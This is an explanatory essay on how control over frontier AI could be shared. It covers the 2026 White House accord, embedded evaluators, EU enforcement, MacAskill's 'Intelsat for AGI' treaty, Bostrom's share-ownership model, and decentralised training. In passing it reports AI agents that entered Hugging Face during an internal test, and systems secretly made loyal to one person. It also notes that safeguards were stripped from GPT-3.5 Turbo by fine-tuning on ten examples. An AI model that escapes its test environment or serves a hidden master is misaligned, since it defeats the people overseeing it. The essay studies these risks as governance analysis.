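The White House accord of 29 September calls for four layers of checks at frontier companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists them as internal controls on models, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The companies are to monitor their models during training as well as after release. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and if the board ignores a warning, the accord gives nobody else the power to act on it.

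The meeting on 3 December set deadlines but no penalties for missing them. Besides hiring an auditor, the companies agreed to announce a process by 31 December for monitoring whether their models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, CNA reports. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report might lead to firmer rules. Voluntary pledges can also weaken when a government changes. After Trump's election in 2024, FedScoop asked 16 companies for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep their promises to President Biden, and only some said they would.

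Embedded evaluators can, in principle, see more than an ordinary auditor. In September Amodei promised a team of outsiders continuing access like employees have, so they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But those supervisors work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct, while embedded evaluators have only the access the company grants.

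The October negotiations showed how much this matters. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts only confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it has made major redactions.

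Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. By November, Amodei wrote, the company had begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI announced its four assessors the same month.

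Employees who talk to evaluators may also be taking a risk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators will learn much less from working on site if employees avoid them.

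Even with good access, evaluators can produce poor findings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative about other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that testing groups of agents involves many more sources of variation than testing a single model. An honest evaluator may therefore approve a system that later misbehaves.

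American states have gone further than the federal government by creating legal duties. Amodei says that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315, an audit law, in Illinois. He groups all three under transparency, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. An audit law can require a company to open its records to an auditor, but the company still decides what to do about any problem the auditor finds unless the law also gives the auditor or the state the power to intervene.

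The European Commission has much stronger powers. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, it supervises general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules with fines. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other overseers have no legal way to get a model withdrawn. But the Commission's authority depends on a company placing models on the European market, and a company could give up its European customers and continue elsewhere, although that would be expensive.

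### Oversight without the power to stop

An inspector who cannot stop a system depends on the controller's consent. Suppose an embedded evaluator concludes that a training run is dangerous. The evaluator can warn the managers, publish the warning if the contract allows it, and resign in protest. If the managers disagree, they can continue the run and hire someone else next year. This kind of oversight works best on companies that already want to behave well but have missed a problem.

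Publicity can make a warning harder to ignore, even when the inspector has no formal power. The Cosmos Institute's essay gives examples from medicine, where a licensing body could refuse to certify practices that rely on unsafe AI tools, an insurer could charge doctors more for using them, and a hospital could refuse to buy them, all without waiting for a legislature to act. But because these institutions affect sales of finished products, they would have little influence over a model its developer kept for internal research, and the agents that entered Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI.

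Supporters of a single controller argue more convincingly that courts and regulators can constrain it without sharing its daily decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, can ground an unsafe aircraft without running the airline. Amodei proposed in June that Congress treat frontier models similarly. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks of these kinds. The law would need protections against political favouritism, because an official could otherwise use this power to punish a company that had offended the president.

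Under such a law, the regulator would share control over releases, but the company would still decide what to build, whom to hire, how to train its models and when to stop them. This seems a reasonable compromise and the most convincing version of the case for one controller, though it includes a little sharing. It keeps most of the speed and clear responsibility of a single controller and removes the company's power to release a dangerous model over everyone's objections.

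A veto over releases comes too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use. Amodei's outline for legislation in November goes further, calling for embedded evaluators and for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes broad preemption, which would let federal law override state rules. None of this is law yet. Even a legal power to intervene may not be enough. OpenAI's board used its right to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

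A national project would be harder to restrain than a company. Its regulator would be part of the same government. Courts and legislators could still object, but they would rely on officials to carry out their orders, and a leader with an obedient AI workforce might no longer need those officials. Foreign governments would have even less recourse, since they couldn't vote out the project's leaders or count on the courts of the project's country to protect them.

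## The case for several governments controlling one AI project together

The main reason to let several governments build the most powerful AI together is that a foreign government with votes in an American AI project would not have to depend on American courts and elections for its protection.

The philosopher William MacAskill sets out such a plan in unusual detail in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after an organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can. He published the plan as unfinished work on a subject he does not intend to pursue, and he expects to be wrong about many of the details.

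### The rules of Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill thinks most of the benefit would come from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it can pause without losing its lead. He adds many other rules only because he thinks the United States would refuse to join without them.

The project would have nine founding members. Five of them (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes alliance and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because they supply things essential to chipmakers, which gives them some power over AI development. MacAskill would like a few democracies to form a coalition before approaching the US, since they would get better terms together than separately.

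Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it off the list so that China is more likely to join later as an ordinary member. Taiwan could join in the same way, under the name "Chinese Taipei" that it uses at the World Trade Organization. MacAskill does not propose China as a founder because he presumes the US would refuse.

Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The plain-English draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix sets the limit for training runs at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. To train anything larger, a member would need the project's approval and have to let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

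A non-member country that respected the limit and did not attack the members would be "in good standing". It could buy access to the project's models, trade in AI products and collect a share of the profits. The members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. They would refuse all AI-related trade with other non-members. These terms are meant to give outsiders a reason not to steal the weights or start a race of their own.

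Under MacAskill's proposal, votes would depend on ownership. The US would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy some of this, but their shares would carry no votes.

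Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). MacAskill favors a simple majority for most decisions because it would make the project faster and more acceptable to Americans. The stricter rule is meant to restrain the US on the few matters where it could do the most damage, such as what values to train into a model, when to deploy it and whether to publish its weights.

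The draft treaty is weaker than this. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but not the founders' separate agreement. If companies bought the entire 23% and only voting shares counted, the US would hold 52 of 77 votes, which is more than two-thirds. Any government thinking of signing should insist on restoring the requirement for the founders' agreement.

The treaty's list of major decisions is longer than the one in MacAskill's summary. It includes which company gets the contract to develop AGI, which countries are in good standing, how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend it, but not whether to start or pause a training run. A general policy on safe development would need two-thirds of the votes, but wherever that policy left room for judgement, the US could decide alone whether training went ahead. The partners would therefore share much more control over deployment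 than over training.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI development. MacAskill worries about AGI but accepts the speed-up because he thinks a project with a big lead could pause and resume without being overtaken. He also expects AI systems to do most safety research eventually, so he would rather have extra time after they arrive than before. Someone who doubts that those systems could be trusted with safety research should reject giving up time before they arrive to gain time afterward.

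Finally, MacAskill wants physical protections in case the US creates AGI and then seizes the data centres. Half the data centres would be in the US, partly because electricity is cheaper there, and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

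MacAskill does not specify whether one leader could shut everything down alone. If so, New Zealand could halt a project worth trillions of dollars, and he suspects that the US would not accept this. He also mentions Lukas Finnveden's milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would protect the partners less, because the US would keep its own chips. The draft treaty includes neither the switches nor the divided weights, so a government that signed it as written would have only its votes to protect it.

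### How the original Intelsat shared power

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how Intelsat began. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was winning the space race, but the US was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success, and a satellite network that reached developing countries would also spread American influence there. The telephone company AT&T was planning its own network, but it had little commercial reason to extend it beyond the US and Europe because most of the traffic was between them.

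In 1962, Congress passed a law to create a private company, COMSAT, which would work with other countries to set up a global satellite communications system. The company was formed on 1 February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of it, and the general public owned the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

The US chose to negotiate with a small group of allies because it feared that the Soviet Union would drag out any talks at the United Nations and that developing countries would want one vote each. In August 1964 it signed an interim agreement with Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries. The agreement, published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), came into force on the first day of signing, two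 years after Congress had acted.

Members had votes in proportion to their expected use of the system, estimated from international telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within American territory, such as those to Hawaii, also counted. Forethought reports that the US began with 60.1% of the votes, that new members could dilute the founders' votes by up to 17%, and that the American share could never fall below 50.5%. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a 17% cut would reduce 60.1% to 49.9%. The starting share was probably nearer 61%.

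Even with this majority, the US needed another 12.5% of the vote for fourteen kinds of important decision, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so they could then help the US overcome European opposition. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

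The interim agreement also obliged the US to negotiate a permanent one, which took effect in February 1973 and capped the American vote at 40%, however much the US used the system. By 1979 Intelsat had taken over management from COMSAT. American negotiators had expected to lose influence and had tried to delay the loss for as long as possible. Early control mattered more to them than later control because it let them choose the type of satellite. They chose satellites that stay above one point on the Earth, which needed cheaper ground stations and suited both poor countries and the American armed forces.

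Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. Regional systems and fibre-optic cables then took much of its business, and in 2001 its members privatised it.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The history of Intelsat is good evidence that the US will sometimes share a technology it could have kept. The US had the rockets, satellites and money to go ahead alone, and its allies had put no serious pressure on it. But it shared power under conditions that AGI might remove.

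The permanent agreement was fairer than the interim one because everybody expected the American lead to shrink. Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 and wait for a stronger bargaining position. Forethought acknowledges that with AGI the lead might grow instead. Yet MacAskill's draft treaty copies the two-stage approach and lets the permanent arrangements wait until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever is sooner. By then the US might need its partners' chips and researchers much less, so the partners would do better to settle the permanent terms at the beginning.

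Intelsat could also operate alongside competitors. The Soviet Union set up a rival network in 1971 that stayed small and would have endangered no one if it had grown. A rival AGI project might destroy a joint project's main benefit, the ability to pause. Intelsat therefore offers little guidance on how to stop a country from building a competing system.

Satellites were easier to divide between civilian and military use than AGI would be. Armed forces built their own classified satellite systems and left the commercial one to Intelsat, but a single AGI system could run a business, plan a battle or break into a network. Forethought thinks that limiting full access to a few close allies would make this overlap manageable, which may be true, but only for those allies.

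Governments had treated telephone and telegraph networks as strategic assets for half a century before Intelsat, and the American government had a monopoly on rockets in the West. By contrast, companies own most AI chips and the leading American models. The US would have to buy, regulate or commandeer a domestic industry before it could bring AI into a joint project.

American dependence on other countries helps the plan. The US needed little more than radio frequencies and places to put ground stations for satellites, but for AI it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Allies can therefore ask for more than they could in 1964, although negotiations between more equal parties may take longer.

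### Buying a share instead of signing a treaty

Foreign governments could also get a say in AGI by buying stock. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines one or more companies that sell shares worldwide and develop AGI under rules set by their host government. In one version, investors from any country, including rival powers, could buy shares in a single American company, with each country limited to perhaps 20%. Some shares would carry many more votes than others, and the company might sell these high-vote shares only to citizens of countries that had accepted a common framework for responsible AI.

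The US would promise not to nationalise the company or single it out for punitive taxes. The company would put some of its data centres abroad, so the US could not seize everything if it broke the promise. Bostrom also hopes that wealthy and powerful shareholders, Americans included, would defend the company to protect their own money.

Bostrom's model is attractive because most of what it needs already exists. Investors and courts understand company law, while an AGI treaty would take years to negotiate and might not work. Private investors could also provide money that many governments would struggle to find. Bostrom doesn't claim great confidence in the model and offers it mainly for comparison with others.

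Bostrom argues that it would be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96, compared with his estimate of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's stock ownership. This difference is real but small, and foreigners too poor to buy shares would be left out of both.

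The more serious problem is that shares can bring profits without control. Anthropic's founders could outvote a foreign fund on general matters, however many shares it bought in the company's planned offering. The host government could also overrule the shareholders. If the White House restricted a model's use by foreigners, as it did with Anthropic's in June, a foreign investor could not restore access by voting its shares.

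Bostrom proposes a technical safeguard for the worst case, in which the US tries to take over the company. Several countries would hold keys and regularly send signed messages to the American data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could stop the machines by withholding theirs. Adding this to ordinary shareholding would give foreign governments a real veto, but the US would have to agree to install it, and negotiating that agreement would be much like negotiating a treaty.

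*Open global investment comparisons and critique* points out that versions of the open global investment model with several companies are not very different from what exists now. That makes the model easy to adopt but limits what it can change. It might make foreign elites less resentful of an American lead, but a government that feared an American seizure of power would still want MacAskill's votes and switches.

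### Would states join, and would they stay?

MacAskill gives several reasons for the US to join a shared project. Partners would share the cost, send researchers and give American buyers priority for chips. If that were not enough, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, close their markets to American AI or build a rival, as Europeans did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. Some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on data centres.

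He admits that many of these demands look unlikely to be met today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that whoever lacked it might lose all power. But he thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as something like electricity or the internet than as the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. His plan therefore depends on a belief that he doesn't expect the leaders of its most important member, the United States, to hold.

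The other founders have a simpler reason to join, since they would probably have no say otherwise. They would worry that the US might leave once it had what it wanted.

In Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them, the question becomes a game between two rival blocs. Each can keep to an agreement on AI safety or break it. If both keep to it, each gets a payoff of 1. If one breaks it, the race resumes and ends either in victory for one bloc or in a catastrophe for both. Defeat and catastrophe count as 0. The expected payoff for the first bloc to defect is

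W × (1 − c) × p

where W is the value of winning, c is the chance of catastrophe and p is the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe.

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and that the first defector wins 75% of the time. With no risk of catastrophe, defecting would be worth 1.5 × 0.75, or 1.125, compared with 1 for staying. A 5% risk lowers the value of defecting to about 1.07, so defecting is still better. A 20% risk lowers it to 0.9, so staying is better for the bloc. The two choices are equal when the risk is about 11%.

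Aarne and Petrie get almost the same result in their Appendix B, where they assume a 10% risk and find that the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. They draw the 10% from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reason that the danger would be greater in a race without coordination, and that races can also lead to wars.

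The value of winning is much harder to justify. Aarne and Petrie choose 1.5 as a compromise between the value for states that care little about gaining more power and the 2 to 10 they suggest for states that value every additional resource equally. For other assumptions, the table gives the risk of catastrophe below which a state does better by defecting.

| Value of winning | First defector wins 60% of the time | 75% | 90% |
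|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the status quo | Defection never pays | 11% | 26% |
| 2 times | 17% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 times | 44% | 56% | 63% |

An agreement between cautious governments could last even if they had only a modest fear of catastrophe. But if either bloc thought AGI would make it supreme for centuries, the agreement would last only if that bloc also believed a race was more likely than not to end in disaster. Aarne and Petrie concede that their analysis is quite sensitive to this number.

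The paper also misstates the risk of catastrophe above which cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning. It gives this threshold as 1/W, but its own formula gives 1 − 1/W. When W, the value of winning, is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, so the error makes agreements look less stable than the model implies. When W is 4, the correct threshold is 75%, not 25%, so the error would encourage far too much confidence in agreements.

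Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe makes agreements look more stable than they are. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most governments would rather lose a race to human rivals than be destroyed in a nuclear war. If defeat is valued at 0.4 instead of 0, a government in the first example does better by defecting whenever the risk of catastrophe is below 18%, up from 11%.

Fear of the other side can also break an agreement that suits both. At a 20% risk, a bloc's payoff is 1 if both stay and 0.9 if it defects first, but only 0.3 if its rival defects first. It should therefore defect at once if it thinks the chance that its rival is about to defect is more than about 14%. Inspections would help even if neither side ever cheated, because each would have less reason to suspect the other.

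Aarne and Petrie think agreements based on inspection would probably last longer than agreements that rely on a ruleset, a set of conditions built into chips to control which computations they can run. If inspectors catch a state cheating, its rivals can resume their own work immediately, so the state gains little. But if a state secretly found a way around a ruleset, its rivals' chips would still be restricted while it built up a lead.

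MacAskill's project has one dominant member and eight weaker ones, which makes it a different sort of game. If the US left, it would have a high chance of success, with half the data centres and probably the company that built the model. But it would have less to gain, since it would already own 52% of the project and decide most things in it. If sole control were worth only 1.2 times the joint arrangement, and the US were 90% sure of getting it, the US would stay as long as it put the risk of catastrophe above about 7%. The best argument for giving the US so many votes is that they reduce what it would gain by leaving.

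However, the risk of catastrophe deters the US from defecting only if defection would make catastrophe more likely. It does in the two-bloc model, because defection restarts a race. If the US took over a project that had no close rival, there might be no race to restart. The partners would then have to deter the US by making the takeover itself more likely to fail. With the same figures but no risk of catastrophe, the switches, divided weights and threats to cut off supplies would have to reduce the takeover's chance of success to below 83%. The physical protections that MacAskill left out of his draft treaty are therefore among the most important parts of his plan.

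### Objections to the plan

An international project could be slow and badly run. MacAskill takes this risk seriously because a slow project might fall behind its competitors and an incompetent one might lose control of its AI. To avoid this, his plan in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) would give other countries meaningful influence over only a few decisions and leave daily management to the US. That should work for hiring, budgets and research, but less well for deployment, which is a major decision under the plan. A company that wanted to release four models in a year would need two-thirds of the votes and the approval of six governments for each one.

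Bostrom adds that staff from many countries would make it harder to keep secrets. This is a strong objection to a global project with nearly 200 members. It is a weaker objection to a project shared by nine allies, but every government that got access would still add people worth bribing or blackmailing.

The plan also excludes most of the world from the important decisions. MacAskill agrees that this is unrepresentative and unjust, but argues that it may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control, because no plan can succeed without the US and the US would not accept less influence. He thinks a United Nations project would be more legitimate but less feasible, and that it could get stuck in the Security Council.

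He tries to compensate the excluded countries with money, access and promises. Their financial stakes would be small, and even India, the most populous country, would receive only about 1% of the equity from the portion he reserves for countries in good standing. The promise not to violate their sovereignty is more valuable in principle, but they could not enforce it against a project with a monopoly on AGI. These offers may make the excluded countries less hostile, but would not give them control.

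American dominance is the hardest objection to answer because MacAskill deliberately built it into the plan. He argues that the US will dominate AI anyway, whether through its companies or its government, and that some constraints are better than none. He also argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group of nine probably doesn't, and each country would demand safeguards out of fear of the others.

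This is a sensible reason to prefer nine governments to one, provided the other eight can see what is happening. Under the draft treaty, major decisions would include rules to stop the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. But an American majority would oversee its daily training, and a contractor, very likely American, would do the work. To check whether the finished model complied with those rules, a partner government would need its own engineers inside that company, and the treaty gives it no right to send any.

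## The case for many separately controlled AI systems

A government that doubts its influence inside a joint project could rely on its own AI system instead. Supporters of this approach want several parties to control separate systems. Each party can act without the others' approval, but the others can respond with systems of similar strength. If a ministry used AI to spread false claims about an opposition party, for example, the opposition and the newspapers could use their own systems to check the claims and trace their source.

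Dividing AI among many separately controlled systems is a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent decision-makers operate under some common rules. It avoids slow joint decisions, and nobody can capture all the AI by seizing one project. But no party can stop another from starting something dangerous, so safety depends on whether the others can defend themselves afterwards.

Companies can spread AI by giving several institutions access to their best models. Developers can publish weights, and people can train models together on computers they own separately.

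### Several users and several suppliers

Giving courts, universities and opposition parties access to a frontier model spreads the ability to run and instruct it across more institutions. A court with the same model as the government could examine a million pages of evidence as quickly as the government's lawyers. But the company that developed the model keeps the weights, decides on updates and can end access. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos in June 2026, every institution that used them lost access at the same time.

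Governments can reduce this dependence by buying from more than one company, as Forethought recommends for armed forces. If an army divides its AI systems equally among three suppliers, and the head of one supplier has secretly made its systems loyal to himself, he controls a third of the army's systems instead of all of them. Davidson thinks even a tenth might be enough for a coup if the other systems did nothing, so the army would also need standing orders to resist. Having three suppliers also makes the plot easier to detect, because the army can give the same test orders to all three and investigate any system that responds differently.

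A second supplier helps only if the buyer can switch to it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train staff to work with it, until removing it becomes very disruptive. A ministry that has used one model for five years and has an untested contract for another has, in practice, one supplier. It could keep both models in regular use, but that would cost more, and both might still depend on the same cloud provider or chip maker.

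### Published weights

Publishing weights disperses more than access does, because the developer can no longer cut anyone off.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that open-weight models matter most to countries that cannot train their own. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in GPU clusters, and China has about 15%. A country without GPUs can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs, without sending its citizens' data abroad.

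Running a published model does not enable a country to build the next one, so the country still depends on the developer, which can stop publishing at any time. Published models also trail the best private ones, by six to nine months according to an estimate that the Stimson Center cites. The leading companies renew that advantage with each new model, so a plotter inside one of them would usually have a stronger model than the people trying to stop him.

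### Training on computers with different owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two easily confused ways of spreading AI training across many computers. A large company can split a training run across its own data centres, which leaves it in full control. Volunteers or small firms can instead pool their computers over the internet, which might disperse power.

Slow connections are the main obstacle to training AI models over the internet. In ordinary training, computers exchange corrections after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (learned numbers) this way over typical home connections would take 5,000 years.

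In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) got around this by having participants communicate less. Each participant trained a complete copy of the model for about 20 minutes, then shared a summary of the changes, compressed by a factor of more than 146. Exchanging the summaries took about 70 seconds. The participants then averaged the changes and began the next round from the same model.

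In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) divided their model, Pluralis-8B, into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine worked on one stage and passed its results on. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training run. The run was 63% as efficient as training in a data centre.

The table shows who controlled what. The computation estimates assume six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or piece of a word in the training text.

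| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 8.6 billion; 500 billion |
| Computation | About 4.8 × 10²³ operations | About 2.6 × 10²² operations |
| Contributors | At least 70 in total, at most 20 counted per round | 330 machines |
| Equipment | At least eight Nvidia B200 chips each | Mostly consumer graphics cards |
| Choice of method and data | The company Covenant AI and its research partners | The company Pluralis Research |
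| Gatekeeper | A validator that scored each contribution and chose which to use | A program that admitted machines and assigned them to stages |
| Weights | Every contributor had a full copy; the developers then published them | Each contributor's machine held one stage; the company's services saved checkpoints |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind, but it was still tiny by frontier standards. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest earlier training runs over the internet used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range. Frontier runs have been growing about fivefold each year.

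The model performed respectably for its size. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6% scored by a 70-billion-parameter Meta model from 2023. Consilience, an earlier 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that the field has mostly focused on showing that such training is possible and has yet to show properly where it can compete on cost.

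Contributors had little say in either run. They could join without being on an approved list, but the developers chose the model's design and its training data. Covenant's developers also changed the training schedule partway through and did the final training for conversation separately. Power over Covenant-72B was dispersed by the decision to publish it, which would have had the same effect if one company had trained it in a single building.

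Pluralis has a different aim. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own a model collectively, without anyone ever holding all the weights. The company's saved checkpoints are a weak point, because anyone with copies of all seven stages could assemble the model. Even if the developers solved that problem, contributors would share control of one system and depend on one another to run it. They would not have the independent systems that the approach in this section relies on for checks.

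### Checks between four kinds of actor

Separate systems need some common rules, at least to stop the richest controller from buying the others. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a polycentric design that draws on the American constitution, with four kinds of actor: people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems. They count an AI system as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. One example is a system that freezes bank accounts when it detects possible fraud. They do not claim that such systems are conscious or have rights.

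The paper distinguishes five forms of power. Economic power is the ability to provide or withhold money and resources. Epistemic power is control over data and what people accept as fact, while narrative power shapes how they interpret those facts. Authoritative power depends on people accepting someone's right to decide, and physical power includes force and control of infrastructure. For now, AI's influence comes mostly through information, but it can spread to the other forms of power, as when an army uses AI to select targets.

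Each kind of actor has ways to limit the others. These are some of the paper's examples:

| | Over people | Over the state | Over enterprises | Over AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | Voting, protest | Strikes, lawsuits, buying elsewhere | Refusing to use them |
| State | Law enforcement, surveillance | | Regulation, antitrust cases | Bans, kill switches |
| Enterprises | Prices, product design | Lobbying, ownership of infrastructure | | Control of training data, limits on capabilities |
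| AI systems | Manipulating choices | Outpacing regulation, misinformation | Automating decisions, disrupting markets | |

The bottom row is the least convincing. A constitutional check lets one body prevent another's abuse, as when a court strikes down an unlawful order, but manipulation and misinformation are themselves abuses. The table therefore gives good reasons to restrain AI systems but little reason to treat them as a fourth branch of government that usefully restrains everyone else.

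The proposed institutions are more practical. Some disperse decisions. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area after an assessment of its effects, public and private developers would compete, and an AI system's authority to decide would expire unless someone renewed it. Others are central, including a ban on letting AI make some decisions, such as criminal sentencing, and an oversight body that could demand documents. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want both kinds because dispersed systems cope badly with sudden shocks, while central ones can fail all at once.

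One case shows a check working without a joint vote. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to set grades for pupils whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. The algorithm marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and public anger forced the government to return to teachers' assessments. The protest succeeded partly because pupils could see their own grades. People have no comparable way to notice a dangerous training run inside a company, so the design relies on its central oversight body for that risk.

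The paper assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, and it warns that the design it proposes could produce many committees and few decisions. Allen and colleagues find that the mainstream AI industry has hardly adopted decentralised governance, and they repeat the complaint that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only".

### Misuse by many hands

The more people control a powerful system, the more likely it is that one of them will misuse it. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a catastrophic attack, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.002% with 20 approved institutions and about 63% with a million independent users who have downloaded the weights.

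How much harm someone could do by misusing a model depends on what everyone else can do with the same model. A bank can use it to find flaws in its own software before a thief does. The model is much less help against an engineered virus, because people would fall ill long before anyone could manufacture a vaccine. The case for many controllers is strong where the threat is propaganda, fairly strong for hacking if defenders get the model first, and weak for weapons that spread faster than any defence.

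Gomes replies that restricting access moves much of the danger elsewhere. People without approved access may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unauthorised software, where nobody can monitor them. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and in a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools.

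This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting weights makes attacks more likely. The smugglers were evading controls on chips, and an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot is probably just trying to get work done. A restriction that skilled people can get around may still stop less skilled people.

Gomes also points out that attackers can remove safeguards from private models. In 2024 Qi and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights OpenAI had not published, by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further) on ten examples. This cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's own service. Keeping weights private therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the examples, test the altered model and close the customer's account, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights.

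### Releases that nobody can reverse

Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. His definition includes models that are harmless when released but that someone could modify to cause such harm. Because a release is so hard to reverse, a developer has to consider beforehand what users might make of the weights after years of improvements.

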